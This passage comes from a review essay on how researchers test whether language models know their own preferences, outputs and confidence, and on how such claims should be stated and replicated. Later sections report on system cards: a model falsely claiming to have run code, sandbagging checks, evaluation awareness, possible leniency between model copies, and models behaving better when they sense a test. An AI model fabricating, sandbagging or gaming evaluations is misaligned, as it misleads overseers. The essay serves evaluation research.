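Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies like Turpin's test what models mention without being asked, whereas their own study tests what models can report. They also gave the model much more help by listing the five attributes in the question, so it only had to supply numbers, while Turpin's models would have had to pick out the cue from everything in the prompt. A model could do well at supplying the numbers and badly at picking out the cue.

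That explains why a model doesn't mention a cue better than it explains why a model falsely denies the cue's influence. It is also little help to users, because someone who asks an assistant why it recommended a certain apartment doesn't know the real reason and so can't provide a list that includes it.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans studied another kind of explanation, in which a model states the rule it uses to sort texts into categories. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* counts their study and Betley's as evidence that models can sometimes put a learned rule into words. The rest of this evidence also seems to show that models succeed only sometimes.

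### Does fine-tuning reveal the ability or create it?

A model may be able to describe its preferences before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning only gives it new ones to describe. Fine-tuning might instead create that ability. Or it might only store a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model then repeats as it would any other fact about Macbeth.

The last possibility is a serious one for the Macbeth experiment. A person who studied fifty of Macbeth's choices could describe his taste without learning anything about herself. A useful control would train a model on the same choices as a record of what Macbeth did, without asking it to imagine being him. If this model's reports were just as accurate, the original result would look more like knowledge of a character than self-knowledge.

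A different objection, called causal bypassing, applies to Betley's result. The training may have taught the models the label "risk-seeking" separately from the habit. Plunkett and colleagues accept that something similar could be true of their own models.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeated the Macbeth experiment with the open Qwen3 models, which let the researchers follow the ability as it developed. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model only on choices and tested copies saved along the way:

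| Saved copy | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned the habit long before it could describe it, so a team that tested only the earlier copy would have reported very little self-knowledge. The delay is also evidence against the simplest version of the stored-fact explanation. If the model's choices had depended on a stored fact that it could easily state, it should have been able to state that fact as soon as its choices were good.

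Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

The 14-billion-parameter model also failed when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The failure therefore depended on how they trained the model, and didn't show that a model of this size lacks the ability. They hypothesize that the model's existing mechanisms can put a preference into words only if it is stored in an early enough layer. If they are right, fine-tuning on choices mostly draws on an ability the model already has, but can also store a preference too late in the layers for that ability to reach it. A Gemma 4 model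 with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately without the delay.

The researchers also looked for signs of causal bypassing. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same choices by one character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38, while in the others, choosing relied most on layer 49.

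This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices share a cause. It doesn't rule out a stored fact about Macbeth, because one fact could produce both. That may not matter much to someone overseeing a model, since the report would still change if the preference did. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy.

Training on correct reports improved models' reports about characters whose weights the researchers had never revealed, so the models must have learned something general about reporting. As with training for better confidence ratings, success after such training doesn't show how well the original model could have done.

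The early Qwen copy is the most worrying case for a developer because it already acted on its new preferences, but would have answered questions about them with precise numbers that were nearly uninformative.

### Recognizing one's own writing

A model's writing style is also a trained habit, and researchers disagree about whether models can recognize their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models two summaries of a news article, one their own and the other by a person or another model, and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also beat guessing overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people.

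Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. The models wrote "security questions", like those a bank uses to identify a customer, whose answers might reveal which model wrote them. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached an even more negative conclusion. They collected an equal number of texts from each of ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, a model classified a single text as its own or not. In the other, it chose which of the ten models had written the text.

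| Study and task | Score without any recognition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues: choose between two summaries | 50% | GPT-4: 73.5% |
| Davidson and colleagues: choose among two, three or five answers | 50%, 33% or 20% | Above chance for some models, below it for others |
| Bai and colleagues: "Did you write this?" | 90%, by always saying "no" | Average of 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones |
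| Bai and colleagues: name the author from a list of ten | 10% | Between 10% and 11% |

The 90% baseline makes the yes/no results hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 100 of its own texts and 900 by others, and labels 80 of its own and 180 of the others as its own. It is clearly good at recognizing its writing, but its accuracy is only 80%, lower than the 90% it would get by always answering "no". The F1 scores are better evidence. The model in this example would have an F1 of 44%, and none of the ten real models reached 30%.

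Asking a model to choose a text's author from a list of ten also tests whether it can tell the other nine authors apart and identify its own name. A model that recognized its own texts perfectly but couldn't tell the other nine authors apart would score only 20%. GPT-5 rejected one option because "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real", so it could not have named itself however familiar the text seemed. For the longer texts, 97.7% of all the models' guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts. The test shows that models are bad at naming authors, but it could easily miss a modest ability to recognize their own style.

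### Does the model recognize its text or just pick the better one?

Davidson and colleagues suspected that models asked to identify their own answer simply choose the best one. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

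The earlier positive result partly fits this explanation. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models Panickssery and colleagues tested, so it would often have chosen its own summary just by picking the better one. Llama 2, the weakest, failed to pick out its own summaries when they were paired with either of the other models'. But GPT-4 was no better at distinguishing its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although a difference in quality should have made Llama 2's easier to tell apart.

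St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) varied the test design within one study, *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, using up to 21 models and four kinds of text. They measured the models' strength by Elo scores, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. When a model had to pick its own text from two in a single prompt, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over the model that wrote the other text.

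They then estimated how accurately models would recognize their own writing if the other author had the same Elo score. The average was 60% with two texts and 54% with one, compared with 50% for guessing. With two texts, the best models scored well above the average: Qwen 3 80B reached 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and Claude Opus 4.1 72%. So some models seem to have an ability that differences in quality can't explain.

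Even this correction may not be enough, because Elo scores reflect people's taste, which may differ from a model's. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges favor text they find predictable, which often includes their own. A model could therefore prefer its own text to an equally good one by another author, and choose it without recognizing it. In the tests with two texts, the models that most often identified their own text also most often rated it higher.

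Style also gives models clues. Llama 3 70B often begins by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often begins with a partial refusal. In Davidson and colleagues' tests with a 100-word limit, Opus identified its answers 82% of the time when they had an introductory phrase of this kind and 62% when they had neither such a phrase nor a refusal. Any attentive reader could learn to use these clues, so a model doesn't need privileged access to use them.

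The studies conflict mostly because their designs differ. Models recognize their own writing best when they compare it with a text by a weaker model or a human. They do worse when they judge a single text, and worst when they have to name the author. The format also changes how models rank. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score with two texts but came eighth with one. Results also depend on the subject of the text. Qwen 3 80B reached about 95% on summaries of how-to articles.

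For some safety measures, it makes little difference whether a model recognizes its own style or only notices a difference in quality. One proposed safeguard has a weaker, trusted model rewrite parts of a stronger model's output. The stronger model might detect the change just because the new text is worse.

### Training a model to claim a text

Fine-tuning makes models much better at recognizing their own writing. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The summaries therefore contained enough clues to identify their source, but the models may have learned those clues during training.

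St. Amand and colleagues showed that such training can work even when the text isn't the model's own. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's texts as its own, and the skill carried over to other versions of the test. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers by several models, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 positions higher than it had before the training. The training had apparently taught it to identify a style and label it as its own. Success after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model knew its own style beforehand.

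### Reacting to one's own text without reporting it

A model may also respond to its own writing in ways that its answers don't show. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five assistants read answers to 20 prompts, written by themselves and by one another. They measured how uncertain each model was about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token, and *H* is 0 when the model is certain. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show the effect.

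"Recognition" may be too strong a word for a model's ability to tell its own writing from other text. A model's own text is mostly predictable to it, and G. and Lindsey found that predictable text makes a model more certain about what comes next. That could happen without anything in the model marking the text as its own. Predictability is also an unreliable sign of authorship. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that summaries written by people were generally more predictable to Ministral 3 8B than its own.

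G. and Lindsey also tested explicit reports. They wrote the beginning of Llama 3.1 70B's answer, then asked the model whether someone had done so. After the request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", they might start the answer with "Haggis is". For five topics with short beginnings like this, the model gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99%.

The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the request with what it stores when asked to describe haggis. The probability fell to 16% for one topic and below 1% for the others. The model apparently compared the answer with what it had intended to say, much as Claude seemed to do when asked about the word "bread" in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Signals related to surprise and uncertainty played no part, since changing only those signals didn't alter the verdict and changing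 everything else reproduced the full effect.

In tests with summaries or security questions, the model has no such intention to check, because it wrote the text in a different conversation. It can judge only by the text's style and quality. A model could therefore fail those tests and still notice when someone inserts words it didn't write into its response.

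## How should a claim about self-knowledge be stated and replicated?

GPT-4 can often pick out its own summary when the alternative comes from a weaker model, but that doesn't show that it would recognize its writing in other situations. The claim "GPT-4 recognizes its own writing" applies to every situation, so two teams can test it in different ones and reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any result. Many conflicts over self-knowledge involve claims that leave out the conditions they were tested under.

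A longer form avoids the problem:

*This version of the model, asked in this way about these items, with this scorer marking the answers, did this at this rate (with an interval), compared with this baseline.*

"Asked in this way" includes the prompt, the temperature, any fine-tuning and whether the model could reason before it answered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises researchers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior they are measuring and can bias the score. "Did this" should name something that others can observe, such as giving higher confidence to right answers. Researchers who want to call this "knowing" can define the word and add it afterwards.

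### Three headlines rewritten

| Published headline | The same finding in the longer form |
|---|---|
| "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell) | At the best layer, a probe on OPT-6.7B's activations correctly classified 64% of 245 sentences by the model as true or false (interval 58% to 70%), judged against the researchers' labels. GPT-4 got 84% by reading the sentences. |
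| Models know what they don't know less well than people do (Yin and colleagues) | On 100 questions from SelfAware, GPT-4 had an F1 of 75% (interval about 63% to 88%) for expressing doubt about unanswerable questions, according to a program that looked for certain phrases. Two volunteers averaged 85%, and doubting every question in the full set gives 47%. |
| "Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" (Song, Mahowald and Hu) | The researchers asked 21 open models, without special training, which of two sentences was better English. On 294 pairs, a model's stated preferences correlated with its own token probabilities at 0.25 or less (give or take about 0.11 for a single model), and about as well with those of near-identical models. |

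The restated first claim drops the word "lying" and reports that an outsider did better than the probe. In the second, the volunteers' score falls inside GPT-4's interval, so 100 questions can't rule out that GPT-4 was as good as they were. (That interval assumes that about 31 of the questions were unanswerable and that GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often.) The third is now limited to models that answered questions about English and hadn't been trained to predict themselves, so it no longer contradicts Binder and colleagues' result for models that had.

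Nobody would use these sentences as titles. But they would fit in an abstract, which is as far as many readers get.

### What 50 trials can show

Suppose a team injects concepts into a model's activations in 50 trials, and the model detects the injection in 10 of them. In 30 more trials without an injection, it raises no false alarms.

The detection rate in this sample is 20%, but another 50 trials would probably give a somewhat different number. The usual formula for this uncertainty is

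standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of trials. Here it gives 5.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 9% to 31%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method is unreliable for small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

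[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 detections in 50 trials, this gives roughly 11% to 33%.

For the false alarms, the usual formula fails completely. With *p* = 0 the standard error is 0, as if 30 quiet trials had proved that false alarms never happen. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the model raises false alarms at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in 30 trials is (1 − *r*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is 9.5%. The data are therefore still compatible with a false-alarm rate near 10%. More trials lower this limit:

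| Trials without a single event | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 0.07% |

The team still has fairly good evidence that the model detects something. If the model said "yes" equally often with and without an injection, all ten of its "yes" answers would fall in the injection trials only about 0.6% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the gap between the two "yes" rates could be from about 6 to 33 percentage points.

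These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the team used only ten concepts, with five trials each, and the model always detected or always missed a given concept, the 50 trials would contain no more information than ten, and the interval would be 6% to 51%. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error three times as large.

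Miller otherwise recommends the usual formula. This only partly conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues, who accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions, as most of Miller's examples have. Many tests of self-knowledge are much smaller. Even a correct interval accounts only for random variation from sampling, not for a biased scorer or a confusing prompt.

### Showing that an ability exists and showing that it doesn't

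One well-controlled experiment can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed experiment shows only that the model didn't do it under those conditions. Another prompt, layer or training run might have given a different result, so a claim that the model can't do it needs evidence from a range of conditions.

Positive results can also be wrong. A team that tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. It should choose the best combination on one set of items and measure the rate on another. It should also report how often the ability appears. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of benchmarks, mentions work by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that a model could solve certain tasks but was unlikely to. Someone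 who relies on a model's warnings needs to know whether it usually shows the ability, not only whether it can.

A null result needs more supporting information. The most important item is the smallest effect that the study would probably have found. Suppose researchers compare how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behavior on the same questions. To have an 80% chance of finding a true advantage of *δ*, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

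*n* = 7.85 × *V*/*δ*²

questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one question. This is a simplified form of Miller's formula. If both models give probabilities, *V* might be 1/9, and finding an advantage of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. If each gives a single answer that is either right or wrong, Miller's assumptions make *V* about 4/9, and the same advantage takes about 3,900 questions. With only 100 questions, the advantage would have to be about 19 points. "We found no significant advantage" would then say very little about an advantage of 5 points, which is larger than many of those found in this field.

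A report of a null result should also include a positive control, a case where the same test does find the ability, such as a model trained to have it. The report should list the prompts, rating scales, layers and strengths the team tried.

Whether the score was near chance or well below it also matters. In Cacioli's data on 20 models that could keep or withdraw their answers, DeepSeek-R1's decisions to keep an answer correlated at −0.80 with the answer being right. These decisions were very informative, and a developer could use them by reversing them. R1 may have misinterpreted the options. Cacioli groups R1 with three models whose decisions were almost unrelated to accuracy and concludes that such models' confidence carries little or no information about individual answers, which is true only of the other three.

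Researchers can't try every possible prompt, so a critic of a null result can always suggest another. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance how much effort to put into elicitation and to limit the conclusion to what was tried, for example, "With these six prompts, we would probably have found an advantage of 5 points or more if one existed, and we did not."

### Does the test deserve its name?

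A precise claim can still mislabel what was measured. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Benchmarks released outside these conferences may be better or worse.

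Two of their recommendations apply directly to self-knowledge. Researchers should state what does not count as introspection, such as a correct guess based on a text's style. They should also separately test any other skill the task requires. For example, a model that has to report a detected concept in a strict format may score poorly because it has trouble with the format.

Validity also requires that different tests of the same ability give similar results, and that a test doesn't just reproduce scores for some other ability, such as general knowledge. In Cacioli's study, the models made one choice before answering (answer directly, ask for a hint or decline) and others afterward, including whether to keep the answer. For 12 of the 20 models, the two kinds of choice led to inconsistent verdicts on whether the model's responses were interpretable. If a benchmark used only one kind and called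 the result "metacognition", the label would be broader than what was measured.

### Lessons from research on people and animals

Psychologists faced these problems long before anyone tested a language model. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choice by the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

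Another of their studies included an outsider baseline. Participants learned lists of words, some of which influenced their later answers, and then guessed which words had influenced them. People who had not taken part also guessed which words had influenced the participants. The outsiders' guesses had no correlation with the real influences but closely matched the participants' own. This suggests that both groups relied on common ideas about what influences people, and that the participants had no special access to the causes of their answers.

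Both groups did badly, however, so we can't infer from this result what a tie would mean if both had done well. If a model and an outsider each predict the model's behavior with 90% accuracy, the model's report is useful even though it isn't privileged, whereas at 10% accuracy it is neither useful nor privileged. Researchers should therefore publish both scores as well as the difference.

The animal research behind Ackerman's games adds another kind of control. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between taking a memory test and declining it for a smaller but certain reward. On some trials they had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on forced ones, so they must have tended to decline when their memory was poor. Without the forced trials, nobody would know how the monkeys would have done on the tests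 they declined.

The monkeys also had to choose before they saw the test pictures, so they couldn't decline just because a particular set looked hard. An experimenter can similarly ask a model to accept or decline a question before showing it the answer options. The model could still judge from the subject of the question, just as a monkey might learn that long delays lead to failure, so the experiment still needs an outsider.

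Personality tests offer another precedent. Clinicians who use a questionnaire such as the MMPI-3 first check whether the person answered in a distorted way, perhaps by exaggerating every problem, and interpret the rest only if the answers pass. Cacioli adapted these checks for language models and tried them on eight artificial response patterns. The checks flagged a program that always kept its answers and one that decided at random, with equal odds, whether to keep each answer. But they passed a program that kept 80% of its answers at random, although its choices also contained no information about which answers were right. The checks can therefore rule out some useless data, but not all of it. Cacioli describes the thresholds as initial values that need replication on other models.

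### Three kinds of replication

"The result failed to replicate" can mean several things, depending on what the second team did:

| What the second team does | What this checks | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyzes the same data | Grading, metric and calculations | The original conclusion depended on the analysis |
| Runs the same test on a new model | How widely the result applies | The models differ, or the original result was a fluke |
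| Runs a new test of the same claim | Whether the claim holds beyond one procedure | The claim was too broad, or the new test measures something else |

Reanalysis is the form of replication that takes the least work, and it can be decisive. Cacioli's corrections to the study of 224,000 answers reversed a ranking without any new model answers. But if the original prompt was misleading, a reanalysis will still be affected by it.

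A failed replication on a new model rarely refutes the original claim, because the two models may differ. A successful one is more informative, because it makes it less likely that the original result came from luck or a peculiarity of the first model.

The most ambitious kind of replication tests the same claim in a new way. Its results are also the easiest to misread, as shown by the apparent conflict between the findings of Binder and colleagues and those of Song, Mahowald and Hu. Agreement between different tests is stronger evidence than a repeat of either one, because different tests are unlikely to share the same flaw.

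A team that wants to explain a disagreement should first reproduce the original result as closely as possible, then vary the model, the prompt or the scorer separately. The unsuccessful attempt to repeat Lindsey's injection test differed from the original in several ways, so the result alone couldn't show which difference mattered. Changing one thing at a time takes more experiments, but each has a clear interpretation.

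### What better evidence costs

A preregistered plan stops a team from presenting the best of many analyses as the only one. It also reduces flexibility and can commit the team to a faulty scorer or training set, as two of Cacioli's plans did. Teams can reduce this risk by running a small pilot first, including a scorer check in the plan, and labeling later additions as unplanned. Preregistration is most useful for tests with many possible settings, such as concept injection, and least useful for early exploration.

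**Item-level data.** Publishing every question, reply, confidence rating and grade lets others reanalyze the results and compare two models question by question. Miller gives an example in which comparing models this way reduces the variance of the comparison by a third, with no extra testing, because both models find many of the same questions hard. But published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private, though outsiders then can't check the results on those items.

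**Human checks of the scorer.** If a scoring program marks about 30% of right answers as wrong, people need to check about 320 right answers to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. Each model's confident and hesitant answers need separate checks, so two models require about 1,300 answers, or 22 hours of work for one person at a minute each. That is a lot of work for a small team, but less trouble than withdrawing a conclusion. A second checker is advisable when the grading involves judgment.

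A claim of introspection needs an outsider baseline, which measures how well another model predicts the behavior of the model being studied. The simplest outsider is a model without special training. Training it on the studied model's past behavior takes more work but makes the comparison fairer. A nearly identical model is fairer still, but if the studied model is closed, probably only its developer has one. A claim that a model's warnings are accurate doesn't need this baseline.

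If a team can do only one of these, it should usually publish the item-level data, because others can then do much of the rest. If the claim is about privileged access, the team should prioritize the comparison with an outside predictor instead.

### How laboratories word their claims

Developers publish system cards, long reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. These reports may influence safety decisions more than academic papers do, and their wording varies even within a single report.

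Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of "self-recognition bias". Researchers told Claude that transcripts of bad behavior came from either Claude or another company's model, then had it grade them. Mythos 5.1 gave scores 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale when told the author was Claude. Because the researchers named the author, the model had nothing to recognize, so "self-preference bias", the label on the card's own chart, is a better name. The difference matters because the card discusses the risk that copies of Claude might be too lenient with one another. That risk is easier to manage if a model favors Claude only when someone names the author than if it can recognize Claude's writing, and this test can't show whether Mythos 5.1 can.

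The same card says that a model made something up and "internally knows it was fabricated". In the example, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one game strategy had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. Researchers used a tool that turns activations into ordinary language, and for that point in the reply the tool produced the description that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

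This is worrying behavior, but "knows" could mean several things. The description suggests that the activations contained information about the fabrication, but showing that the model used it would take an experiment that changed the activations. Anyone who read the conversation could also see that the model had no way to run code. The result comes from transcripts that monitoring had mostly flagged as concerning, so it gives no rate for ordinary use. A more careful version would be: "In one flagged conversation, as an early version of Mythos 5.1 made a false claim, a tool for interpreting activations described the claim as invented."

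The card reports one null result more carefully. Anthropic looked for sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor performance, in 500 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6% in the first group and 1.0% in the second, assuming that the grader would catch every case. If it would catch only half, these limits double. The test lacks a positive control, such as transcripts from a model instructed to sandbag, which would help measure how many cases the grader catches.

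Summaries tend to drop such details. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes the sentence "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The sentence gives neither the number of attempts nor what would have counted as an indication. It is about hacking, but many claims about self-knowledge have the same form.

For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic also ran about 25 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's circumstances. The model's average self-rating was 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and its views were consistent across interviews. This consistency doesn't show that the reports are accurate, since a model that had learned a standard answer would also repeat it. 89.8% of responses included a warning that the model's reports were unreliable because it lacked strong introspective abilities.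 Another common warning was that training may have taught the model to answer positively. Anthropic doesn't treat this second warning as a sign of advanced self-awareness and suggests that it may come from text in the training data. That explanation is sensible, but it applies equally to the positive ratings. "Rated its situation 4.41 out of 7" is therefore a safer description than the card's statement that the model "feels generally positive".

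Percentages can also be unclear. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic reported a high score for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the wording leaves it unclear how common this awareness is. A transcript counts toward the 43% only if a judge model finds that readouts of the activations connect the idea of being tested to a concrete choice. Lower scores include cases where the idea is present but unconnected to any choice, so the model may treat the situation as a test in more than 43% of transcripts. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, which readers need to decide how far to trust the other tests.

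The contribution to the same card by METR (2026), an outside evaluator, is a better example of how to word a claim, although it concerns the ability to do AI research. METR gives the date of its observations, says it had access through the developer's interface and some information from Anthropic, identifies the early version it tested and names the task that most influenced its opinion. It marks one conclusion as a belief and another as uncertain, and discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

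Publishing a dated list of corrections is also good practice, because it lets anyone who cites a number check whether it has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and had such a list two days later. The corrections included wrong model names on three figures and a wrong effort setting for one result.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Mythos 5.1 card comes somewhat closer, with counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals to answer on a test of factual knowledge. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. These totals don't show whether the model declined the questions it would have got wrong. Publishing confidence ratings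 for the same questions would take little extra work, since the developer already has the grades.

### Which mistake is worse?

People can misjudge a model's self-knowledge by trusting its reports too much or by missing an ability it has. Which mistake is worse depends on how they plan to use the claim.

For the model that detected 10 of 50 injections, the interval runs from 11% to 33%, and which end matters depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants the model to raise an alarm when someone tampers with its activations should plan for 11%, which is far too low for that purpose because the model would miss about nine of every ten attacks. Evaluators who alter activations to test the model, and need it not to notice, should plan for 33%. At that rate, the model would notice at least one of ten independent tests 98% of the time. Even at 11%, it would notice at least one 69%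 of the time, which is still high enough to worry the evaluators.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on how the claim will be used. Anyone who relies on an ability should assume the model lacks it until there is good evidence for it, and anyone who needs the model to lack an ability should assume it is present until a well-designed null result suggests otherwise. With these defaults, the company may ignore useful warnings, and the evaluators may spend money guarding against an ability the model doesn't have.

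For everyday uses, such as deciding which answers to double-check, trusting a model's self-reports too much is probably the more common mistake. People can eventually discover it by grading the answers and finding that "95% sure" was often wrong. Missing an ability can be harder to discover. If a model can tell when researchers are testing it and behaves better as a result, its results will look reassuring even if they repeat the same kind of test many times. Missing an ability is therefore the more serious mistake in evaluations of dangerous behavior, and a null result used to support one needs a positive control and a stated upper limit.
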